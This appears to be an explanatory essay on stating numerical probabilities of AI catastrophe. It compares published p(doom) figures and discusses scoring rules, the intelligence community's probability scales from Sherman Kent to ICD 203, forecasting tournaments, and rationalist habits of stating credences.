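# The Case for Stating Numerical Probabilities of AI Catastrophe

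## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe says

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Such a figure measures how strongly one person believes that a particular event will happen. In discussions of AI, p(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term AI catastrophe is broader and covers any event caused by AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Many people who warn of such events call the risk "serious" or "real" without giving a number. Intelligence analysts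 and forecasting researchers argued over whether to give numerical probabilities on other subjects long before the question came up for AI.

### The parts of a complete estimate

A complete estimate includes the event, the deadline, any conditions, and the person whose belief it is. Changing any of these changes what the percentage means.

Three other figures of about 10 percent came out in the same year as Hubinger's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one from a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another from a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave estimates over repeated rounds. For the third, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from an earlier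 survey of AI researchers.

| Who gave it | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | Over 10% |
| Median expert in LEAP | AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Experts in the Delphi study | Catastrophic harm from one area of AI risk, for example over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | Business as usual | At least 10%, for 18 of 24 areas |
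| Median of 241 language models | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% |

The events differ widely in severity. In the Delphi study a financial loss can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, adds that some people count only disasters from misaligned AI (systems with goals that their makers did not intend), while others also count deliberate misuse. The word "could" in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves open whether the 10 percent is for AI killing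 all humans or for AI becoming able to.

A disaster's immediate death toll and its effect on humanity's long-term future also need separate probabilities, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out formally. If C is a catastrophe of some stated size and E an existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C).

The last term covers the possibility that people could lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without a disaster. If, for example, a speaker puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, the chance that its effects would be permanent at one in five, and the probability of the gradual route at 1 percent, then the speaker's existential probability is 3 percent. That speaker could truthfully answer either "10 percent" or "3 percent" to a loosely worded question.

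For any given event, a later deadline can only raise the probability. LEAP's median expert, assuming rapid progress, gave 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent within a decade is about 1.05 percent a year, while 10 percent by 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year. Many published figures have no date, as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns. The question that Kauk reused has no date either. The middle 90 percent of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and some of that spread may come from respondents having different time spans in mind.

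When people repeat a conditional probability, they can easily leave out the condition. LEAP asked about a slow world, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median probability for 2100 is 2 percent in the slow world and 10 percent in the rapid one. Each figure assumes that its world comes about, so an overall forecast has to weight each by the probability of that world. Someone who thought these were the only two possibilities and gave the rapid one a 30 percent chance would arrive at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent.

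A summary of someone's probability can also add a condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", while CBS News summarised the same statement without that condition. The difference is large, because a person can think extinction quite likely if nobody takes precautions and still expect people to take them.

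A stated probability may not be the belief of the person credited with it, or of any one person. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, and moves the deadline forward by about six years, although the article gets both right. LEAP's "median expert" refers to the middle answer to each question, so the figures for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people. Kauk cautions that the language models' outputs are not beliefs, and thinks their 10 percent figure plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written.

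Estimates can be compared once all four parts are specified. If all humans died within ten years, more than a tenth of the people then alive would have to die within some five-year period, which is how LEAP defines a catastrophe. So anyone who gives extinction within a decade over 10 percent must also give LEAP's catastrophe over 10 percent by 2036. LEAP's median expert gave it 5 percent by 2050, assuming rapid progress. A reporter could quote both Hubinger and the panel at "10 percent" even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

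### Credence and frequency

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. It is usually given a precise meaning through betting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. For someone with a credence of 10 percent in rain tomorrow, or odds of 9 to 1 against, 10 cents is the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

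A credence can describe a one-off event, because this definition doesn't require that the event has happened before. *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of two sports teams that have never played each other. A spectator can still think one of them is 20 percent likely to win, and bet on it at 4 to 1. A credence can also describe an event that has already happened. In Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, so a 50 percent credence in heads describes the person's ignorance, not a property of the coin.

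The winner of a bet on the end of the world could hardly spend the money. A man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, and it would have paid a million pounds. The standard solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, without placing a bet. A comparison with a lottery serves the same purpose. A person whose credence in extinction is over 10 percent thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

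A frequency, by contrast, is the share of cases in some group, the reference class, in which a thing happened. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), opens with a famous example from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Some thinkers have held that probability is nothing but frequency, but this view has trouble with single events. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that one particular person's "probability of death" has no meaning.

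Humans have never gone extinct, and nobody would be left to record it if they did, so Hubinger's 10 percent is a credence rather than an observed frequency. Frequencies can still inform a credence. For example, a surgeon who knows that 3 in 100 patients die in an operation starts from 3 percent when estimating the next patient's risk. For AI catastrophe, one could start from how often species die out, or how often some cause has killed a large part of humanity, but it is far from clear that these are the right comparisons.

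### Calibration and scores

Even if a credence only describes someone's state of mind, a long series of credences can be checked against events, though a single credence strictly between 0 and 1 more or less can't be shown wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so that about 17 percent of the things given a 17 percent probability happen. Some superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within months or a few years, are well calibrated. The Cosmos Institute accepts this but points out that calibration describes a forecaster's habits over hundreds of questions and doesn't guarantee any one answer, least of all an answer about something unprecedented.

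Calibration is also a weak test by itself. Suppose it rains on half the days of the year. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster says 80 percent before every wet day and 20 percent before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it rained after every 80 percent forecast, but was closer to the truth every day. Some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

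Forecasting researchers therefore use scores that compare each forecast with its outcome. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Of the two weather forecasters, the one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 and the badly calibrated one scores 0.04.

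Under this rule, people get their best expected score by stating their real credence. Someone whose real credence is 60 percent can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if they say so. If they exaggerate to 90 percent, their expected score worsens to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

The logarithmic score is ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so zero is perfect and more negative scores are worse. It differs most from the Brier score when something happens that the forecaster had thought very unlikely. If the forecast was 1 percent, the Brier score is 0.98, and if it was 0.1 percent, the Brier score is 0.998, which is hardly worse. The logarithmic scores for the same two forecasts are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0 percent scores minus infinity.

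### Three positions on stating a number

The plainest argument for stating a number is that words hide differences of opinion. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered the question by saying she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0 percent, she said it was more like 15. People can give such figures without thinking they are precise. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the probability at 10 to 20 percent, but he also told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that people who estimate such things are "really just making a wild guess".

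Others oppose giving any number because they think nothing justifies one. The Cosmos Institute argues in an essay that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30 percent was wrong, since the estimate allows for both catastrophe and its absence. By contrast, the next year's parish records could have proved John Graunt's 17th-century mortality estimates wrong. The Institute recommends that researchers work on claims that could be proved wrong in the same way, such as predictions about which training methods produce deceptive behaviour.

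Still others would state a range, or a word from an agreed list, such as an official lexicon that assigns a numerical range to each probability word. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the appeal of giving two figures instead of one with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. As many as four sides might have one, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. If you had to name a single probability, you might well say 1/3, but that figure would not tell your listener that you had seen only half of the die. The betting definition also allows for a range, since a person may be willing to buy a bet on an event only below 5 cents and to sell it only above 20.

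The disagreement comes down to several narrower questions:

- Do listeners understand a word such as "unlikely" in roughly the same way? If they do, or if a published table can bring them to, numbers lose much of their advantage.
- Does a rough estimate carry any information, or is even its first digit noise?
- Do numbers bring real disagreements to light, or do they create apparent ones between people who have different events in mind?
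- Can pooling, which combines many people's probabilities into one, improve on the individual guesses? The Cosmos Institute doubts it, since nobody can test the average either.
- Can anyone score, or sensibly revise, a forecast of an event that has not happened and might leave no one to do the scoring?
- Does a number make people take a warning more seriously, or less, or does it leave them thinking that somebody has measured something?

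## The campaign against vague language in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have argued about numerical probabilities since the early 1950s. Like people who warn about AI, they have to tell officials about events that may never happen, often with no record of similar events to count. Reformers believe that a phrase such as "a serious possibility" leaves officials guessing at what the analyst thinks. They base much of their case on episodes in which they believe a vague phrase did harm.

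### Sherman Kent's odds table

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Stalin. They called an attack that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that drafted such estimates, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had had in mind. Kent said that his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they approved the sentence. Each gave a somewhat different answer, with the lowest at 20 to 80 and the highest at 80 to 20.

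The disagreement inside the board troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the 29th estimate in the series, and he wondered whether the members had really agreed on any of the others. The State Department official had asked what the phrase meant, but the board members had no reason to ask each other because they thought they agreed.

Kent's evidence is his memory, thirteen years later, of an informal poll of a small board, although researchers have since run proper experiments on how people read such words. No invasion came in 1951, but that doesn't show which member gave the best odds, since even the one who said 80 to 20 allowed a one-in-five chance that none would come.

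Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a table that tied phrases to odds. They first gave each of 11 phrases a number, but decided that their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them anyway. On the second try, they started from the numbers and used only five bands.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
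| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent and Foster kept the word "possible" out of these bands. They wanted analysts to use it only when something was neither certain nor impossible and they could not estimate its odds, and never to put an adjective in front of it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" hinted at the odds.

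Even Kent did not ask for odds on everything. Someone who sees no basis for odds on AI catastrophe could follow his rule and say only that it is possible. Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt officials to make contingency plans, if analysts didn't overuse the word. But by his account, when analysts declined to estimate something, officials asked what the government was paying them for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. The analysts usually gave in. Once they had to estimate how another country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated the figures from the caveats.

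Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer could convey only a general sense of speculative matters. One of them told Kent that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well" because a plain "probably" would have implied evidence that the analyst didn't have. Kent thought this was fudging, since the writer hints at odds without stating any. He unhappily conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers would miss a precise meaning however hard the writer worked on it.

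The table never became official. Some people laughed at it, some important ones never bothered to find out what it was, and Foster left early on. The vocabulary also kept growing. General Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, seems to have introduced "we believe" as a synonym for "probably" in his handwritten revisions, and no drafter was in a position to tell him that this broke the rules. Analysts then combined the synonyms. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, "we believe it likely" should strictly mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, though hardly any writer intends that. The interpreters of aerial photographs had their own definitions, and called a building a "possible" factory if it was more likely to be a factory than anything else they had considered.

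Kent gave up on a fixed vocabulary and instead kept urging his colleagues to avoid vague language. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser reviewed declassified national estimates from 1964 to 1994. They reported in 2012 that 96 percent of the key judgments expressed probability in terms with no clear numerical equivalent.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

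Reformers' best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion. In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate the plan. Their *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance* that senior officials cited this judgment repeatedly over the following weeks as they debated whether to go ahead. The exiles landed in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

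Accounts differ on what number the phrase stood for. According to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, a report of a talk by Friedman, the Chiefs avoided saying "three out of ten" because they did not want to sound mathematical. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, an online post, repeats the version in *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. In that version, the adviser who wrote the phrase later said he had meant 25 percent, while Kennedy took it to mean better odds. If the adviser said this only after the invasion had failed, a low number would have made his judgment look better.

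The memorandum complicates the story, because the Chiefs accompanied their vague phrase with specific warnings. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or on follow-on forces, and that supplies would be inadequate against determined resistance. Their information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- or third-hand, so they asked for an independent evaluation. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* notes that they were also judging an earlier version of the plan, in which the exiles would land near the town of Trinidad.

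The figure "30 percent" alone would have left out the same conditions as "a fair chance" did, and it would also have referred to a different landing from the one that took place. But officials would have found it harder to quote in favour of going ahead.

### The Iraq estimate and the official scales

US agencies occasionally tried using numbers. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University. The agency ended the trial, although some of its later reports still gave chances out of ten.

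Wider reform followed the attacks of September 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate attached confidence levels to its judgments without explaining what the levels meant. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. In 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly, and in 2007 the director of national intelligence issued a set of standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

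The Iraq case only partly supports the campaign for numbers. The main problem was that the analysts were wrong about the weapons, and stating percentages would not have improved their sources. A clear explanation of what "high confidence" meant might at least have led readers to ask what that confidence was based on.

Memories of Iraq also affected the numbers that officials gave in the spring of 2011, when they debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that President Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading. Friedman explained some of the spread in a radio interview (WUSF, 2014). The lowest figure came from a CIA "red team" assigned to look for weaknesses in the case. Michael Morell, the CIA's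 deputy director, gave 60 percent and told Obama that he had set it a little low because he remembered the Iraq assessment. Some of these numbers therefore reflected a person's role or caution as well as the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure, which is clearer.

The first version of ICD 203 told analysts to give a level of confidence but did not define the term, and agencies came to use it in different ways. The revised version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, and confidence concerns how good the basis for that judgment is. Analysts may not put both in the same sentence. In practice the two are hard to keep apart, as the National Intelligence University shows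 with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but it makes no sense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence.

ODNI requires analysts to express likelihood by choosing from terms that cover seven bands. Britain has a similar scale. The UK government says its Defence Intelligence organisation developed the original version in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

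| US terms | US range | British terms | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
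| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

An American analyst who puts an event at 42 percent has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate calls it "a realistic possibility". Two close allies can therefore mislead each other unless they consult the official tables that define these terms. Kent would also have disliked the British phrase because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility".

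The scales are also awkward for events that are improbable but very bad. A 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe would be "very unlikely" in American terms, "highly unlikely" in British ones, and "almost certainly not" in Kent's table. Kent himself noted in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than intended. At the bottom of the American scale, "remote" covers both a 1 percent risk and a 4 percent risk.

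ODNI wants clear judgments so that readers understand what the analyst meant and so that someone can later check whether the analyst was right. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Technical amendments since 2015 have dealt with matters such as annual training and the role of an ombuds office, and have not changed the seven probability bands.

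Many analysts may rarely use the bands. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments estimated that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts mostly wrote just "likely" or "unlikely". The writer thinks seven bands require overly fine distinctions and proposes four, including one that defines "possible" as 30 to 50 percent, although Kent had wanted no odds attached to that word.

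By contrast, Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, asks for one usable probability. Jackisch, who lists an affiliation with a methodology lab at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, starts from how often similar events have happened. The analyst then adjusts that frequency towards a personal judgment of the case, and may adjust it further when the judgment rests on better evidence and expertise. If similar countries had attacked in 10 percent of cases and the analyst thought 40 percent was right for this one, the final figure would be between the two.

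### Tetlock and the forecasting tournaments

Tetlock objects to what he calls "vague verbiage" mainly because it lets forecasters avoid accountability. In the 1980s he sat on a committee of experts on preventing nuclear war. Hardly anyone had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, yet both liberals and conservatives soon explained them in ways that fitted their existing beliefs. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner argue that vague words make it easy to reinterpret a forecast after the fact. A forecaster who gave an event "a fair chance" can later say the phrase meant better than even if the event happened, or well below even if it didn't.

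Forecasters have good reason to like vague words. People tend to treat any forecast above 50 percent as a prediction that the event will happen, so an analyst who says 70 percent will look wrong three times in ten, even if perfectly calibrated. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. It is hard to know from one battle whether the general judged badly or was unlucky.

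Tetlock's remedy is to collect many numerical forecasts and score them together. Suppose one commentator writes that AI "could well" cause a catastrophe within ten years, and another puts the chance at 10 percent. After ten years, the second commentator's Brier score is 0.01 if no catastrophe has occurred and 0.81 if one has, while the first commentator's forecast can't be scored.

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a large test of this approach in a series of forecasting tournaments. It asked five research teams for probabilities on questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. The tournaments included nearly 500 questions, each with an outcome clear enough to score. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist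 Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. By Tetlock and Gardner's account, it beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The volunteers with the best records became the first superforecasters.

Few of these questions came with good statistics, but some people still forecast better than others year after year, which they could hardly have done if their numbers had been arbitrary. A later study used 888,328 of the project's forecasts to test how much rounding reduces accuracy.

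However, all of the scored questions resolved, most of them within about a year. Tetlock's argument is therefore strongest for people who make many short-range forecasts, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next summer. It applies much less well to someone whose only forecast is a probability of human extinction by 2100.

### Why agencies keep words, and Friedman's reply

The UK government says its analysts write "unlikely" instead of a percentage because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a number as more precise than it is. The US National Intelligence Council gave much the same reason in a note printed in some of the joint estimates it produced during the 2000s, saying that exact numbers would imply more rigor than the analysts intended. Some defenders of vague wording also fear that precise numbers could bias analysts or decision-makers.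 Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such fears in experiments with national security professionals.

The British position is somewhat odd, because the government publishes the numerical meaning of every term. Anyone who looks up "highly unlikely" finds that it means 10 to 20 percent. The worry about false rigor is therefore a reason to avoid narrow figures such as 13 percent, but not to withhold rough ones.

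Friedman replies in *War and Chance* that an official who avoids numbers still has to judge the odds. Sending troops makes sense only if the chance of success is high enough to justify risking lives and money, so whoever gives the order has judged that chance, even if nobody has stated it. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked for more troops in Afghanistan and described his plan as offering the best prospect for success. He did not say how likely the plan was to succeed, and even the best available plan can have a poor chance of working.

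Some invented figures for the Bay of Pigs show what is at stake. Suppose that success would have been worth 100 units to the United States and that failure would have cost 50. If p is the probability of success, the invasion is worth attempting only if

100p > 50(1 − p),

which means that p must be above one third. At 30 percent the expected result is a loss of 5 units, and at 60 percent it is a gain of 40. An official who read "a fair chance" as 60 percent would have gone ahead, and one who knew that the Chiefs meant 30 percent would have called the landing off. Friedman sees this as the clearest benefit of better estimates, which can keep leaders from taking risks that they do not fully understand.

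The same reasoning limits how much precision anyone needs. In this example, Kennedy only needed to know whether the chance was above or below a third, so "between 20 and 30 percent" would have served as well as an exact figure. A more precise estimate helps when the probability is close to the point where the decision changes, or when the same estimate will be used by people who would act at different probabilities. A published probability of AI catastrophe has many such users. A government might consider an inexpensive safety rule worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent and a halt to AI development only at a much higher one, and it could not tell from the word "serious" whether the risk had passed either threshold.

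## Why rationalists and effective altruists state their credences

Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, often say things like "I put 15 percent on that" in ordinary conversation. The rationalist community formed around a few blogs about how people reason and how to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Both groups worried about advanced AI long before most people did, and the custom of quoting a p(doom) largely comes from them. Their theoretical reason for thinking in probabilities is about a century old, but they state those probabilities to others for more recent and practical reasons.

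### The betting argument

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed the betting definition of credence in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti soon developed the same idea independently. Both saw that someone whose odds on different events are inconsistent with each other will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

Suppose three candidates are standing in an election. Vera gives Adams a 40 percent chance, Baker 30 percent, and "Adams or Baker" 60 percent. By her figures, a ticket that pays a dollar if Adams wins is worth 40 cents, a ticket on Baker 30 cents, and a ticket on either of them 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her the two single tickets for 70 cents and buys the combined ticket from her for 60 cents, so she starts 10 cents down.

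| Winner | Vera collects | Vera pays out | Cost of the tickets | Vera's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $1 | $1 | 10 cents | Loses 10 cents |
| Baker | $1 | $1 | 10 cents | Loses 10 cents |
| The third candidate | Nothing | Nothing | 10 cents | Loses 10 cents |

Vera is safe from this trade only if her third figure is the sum of the first two, as the rules of probability require. De Finetti proved more generally that anyone whose credences break those rules is open to a Dutch book.

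People can easily make Vera's mistake about AI. Someone might put the probability of extinction at 10 percent from misaligned AI, 5 percent from deliberate misuse of AI, and 10 percent from AI of any kind. If the first two can't both happen, the third figure should be at least 15 percent. If the same person had called all three "unlikely", nobody would have noticed a problem.

The betting argument rules out some combinations of credences, but rarely a single credence. Giving extinction 1 percent and survival 99 percent is coherent, and so is the reverse. The argument also assumes that people have one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Someone whose buying price is lower than their selling price can refuse the bookmaker's bets.

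The theorems behind Bayesian reasoning don't oblige anyone to state a number. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Bayesian Mindset*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that they require people to act as if they had probabilities, much as most people eat about the same number of calories every day without counting them. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a critical post on the rationalist site LessWrong, goes further and argues that the theorems generally leave room for other kinds of correct reasoning.

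### From blogs to grantmakers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, made much of the practical case in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005). He retells a story about physics students who find that the side of a metal plate facing a radiator is cooler than the far side. They try to explain this with physics terms, but the real cause is that their teacher turned the plate around. Those terms would have fitted the opposite result equally well, so the students had explained nothing.

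Yudkowsky's remedy is to score a theory by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. In an experiment with ten possible results, one scientist might give each result 10 percent, while another gives 55 percent to a favourite and 5 percent to each of the other nine. The first scientist scores −2.3 whatever happens. The second scores −0.6 if the favourite comes up and −3.0 if it doesn't. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, nobody can get credit for a bold prediction without risking a worse score.

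Yudkowsky began writing in 2006 for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of betting markets. LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Members of the community also built public registers of predictions, such as PredictionBook, which opened in 2008. Its users enter a claim, a probability and a date, and can later see how well calibrated they were. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published predictions every year, on subjects from world events to his own life, and then scored them. Karnofsky calls Alexander's calibration impressive.

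When Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* came out, Alexander reviewed it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and thought his readers would already know most of its techniques. But he also reported that the best forecasters seldom do explicit calculations, and that the top one, Tim Minto, made hundreds of updates without ever using Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The forecasting tournaments are therefore better evidence for giving a number at the end of one's thinking than for calculating it.

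Effective altruists began stating their credences because they had money to give away. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts*, wrote that grants by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, depended on uncertain, subjective judgments, such as what would happen without the grant. A year later, in *Reasoning Transparency*, he advised analysts to state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it, so that readers can tell how far to change their minds. Words such as "likely" are often enough, but a probability is sometimes worth the extra effort, partly because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently.

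Muehlhauser's examples vary widely in form. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI within 20 years a probability of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", because its case for working on AI risk rested on that claim. Muehlhauser was 70 percent confident that high-level machine intelligence was between 10 and 120 years away, and called the estimate unstable. By contrast, a colleague used a statistical model to estimate a 0.70 percent chance per decade of a solar storm on the scale of 1859. Muehlhauser also lists kinds of support that scientists rarely admit to in papers, including a vague impression from talking to experts. So even in this much-cited statement of the norm, he asks writers to give a number only where a claim matters enough, and to say where the number came from.

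Others treat stating their credences as closer to a duty. In *The Precipice*, which gives probabilities for a list of existential risks, Ord (2020) suspects that some people avoid numbers because they don't want to be pinned down. He wants to be pinned down so that others can improve on his estimates.

Karnofsky hopes that stating probabilities could also clarify political debates. When he followed a debate in Congress over a spending bill, he could not tell whether the speakers disagreed about what the bill would do or about whom they cared for. If both sides gave probabilities for the bill's effects, listeners could separate the two questions and later check who had predicted better. Someone who disguised a difference in values as a difference in predictions would build up a bad record. As with Tetlock's tournaments, this works only for events that happen soon and often.

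### Scott Alexander's two defences

Alexander wrote his first defence, Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), after attending a class at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques. The teacher asked the class to suppose that a computer had a 5 percent chance of breaking down each month. One student objected that nobody could know this and that any number would be made up. The teacher replied that even a made-up number would be informative, since 1 percent is very different from 99 percent.

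Alexander agrees, and claims that even a guess that is wrong by a factor of four is better than no information, which he models as a random number between 0 and 100. Brier scores, where lower is better, support this claim. If the real risk is 20 percent, a person who says 5 percent can expect a score of 0.18, while random numbers average 0.33. But if the real risk is above about 37 percent, random numbers do better than a guess of 5 percent.

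Alexander recognises that few people who refuse to give a number would otherwise choose one at random. The serious alternative is to go by intuition, so he turns to a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In its usual version, 1 percent of the women have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but most doctors put it at about 80 percent.

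Alexander imagines a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is. He argues that if she makes up a figure and does the calculation, she will often do better than colleagues who rely on intuition. If she guesses 10 percent, which is ten times too high, she gets 48 percent, still closer than the usual answer of 80 percent. If she guesses 0.1 percent, ten times too low, she gets 0.8 percent, which is too low by about the same factor as the usual answer is too high. Her guess can therefore be very poor and still give her an advantage.

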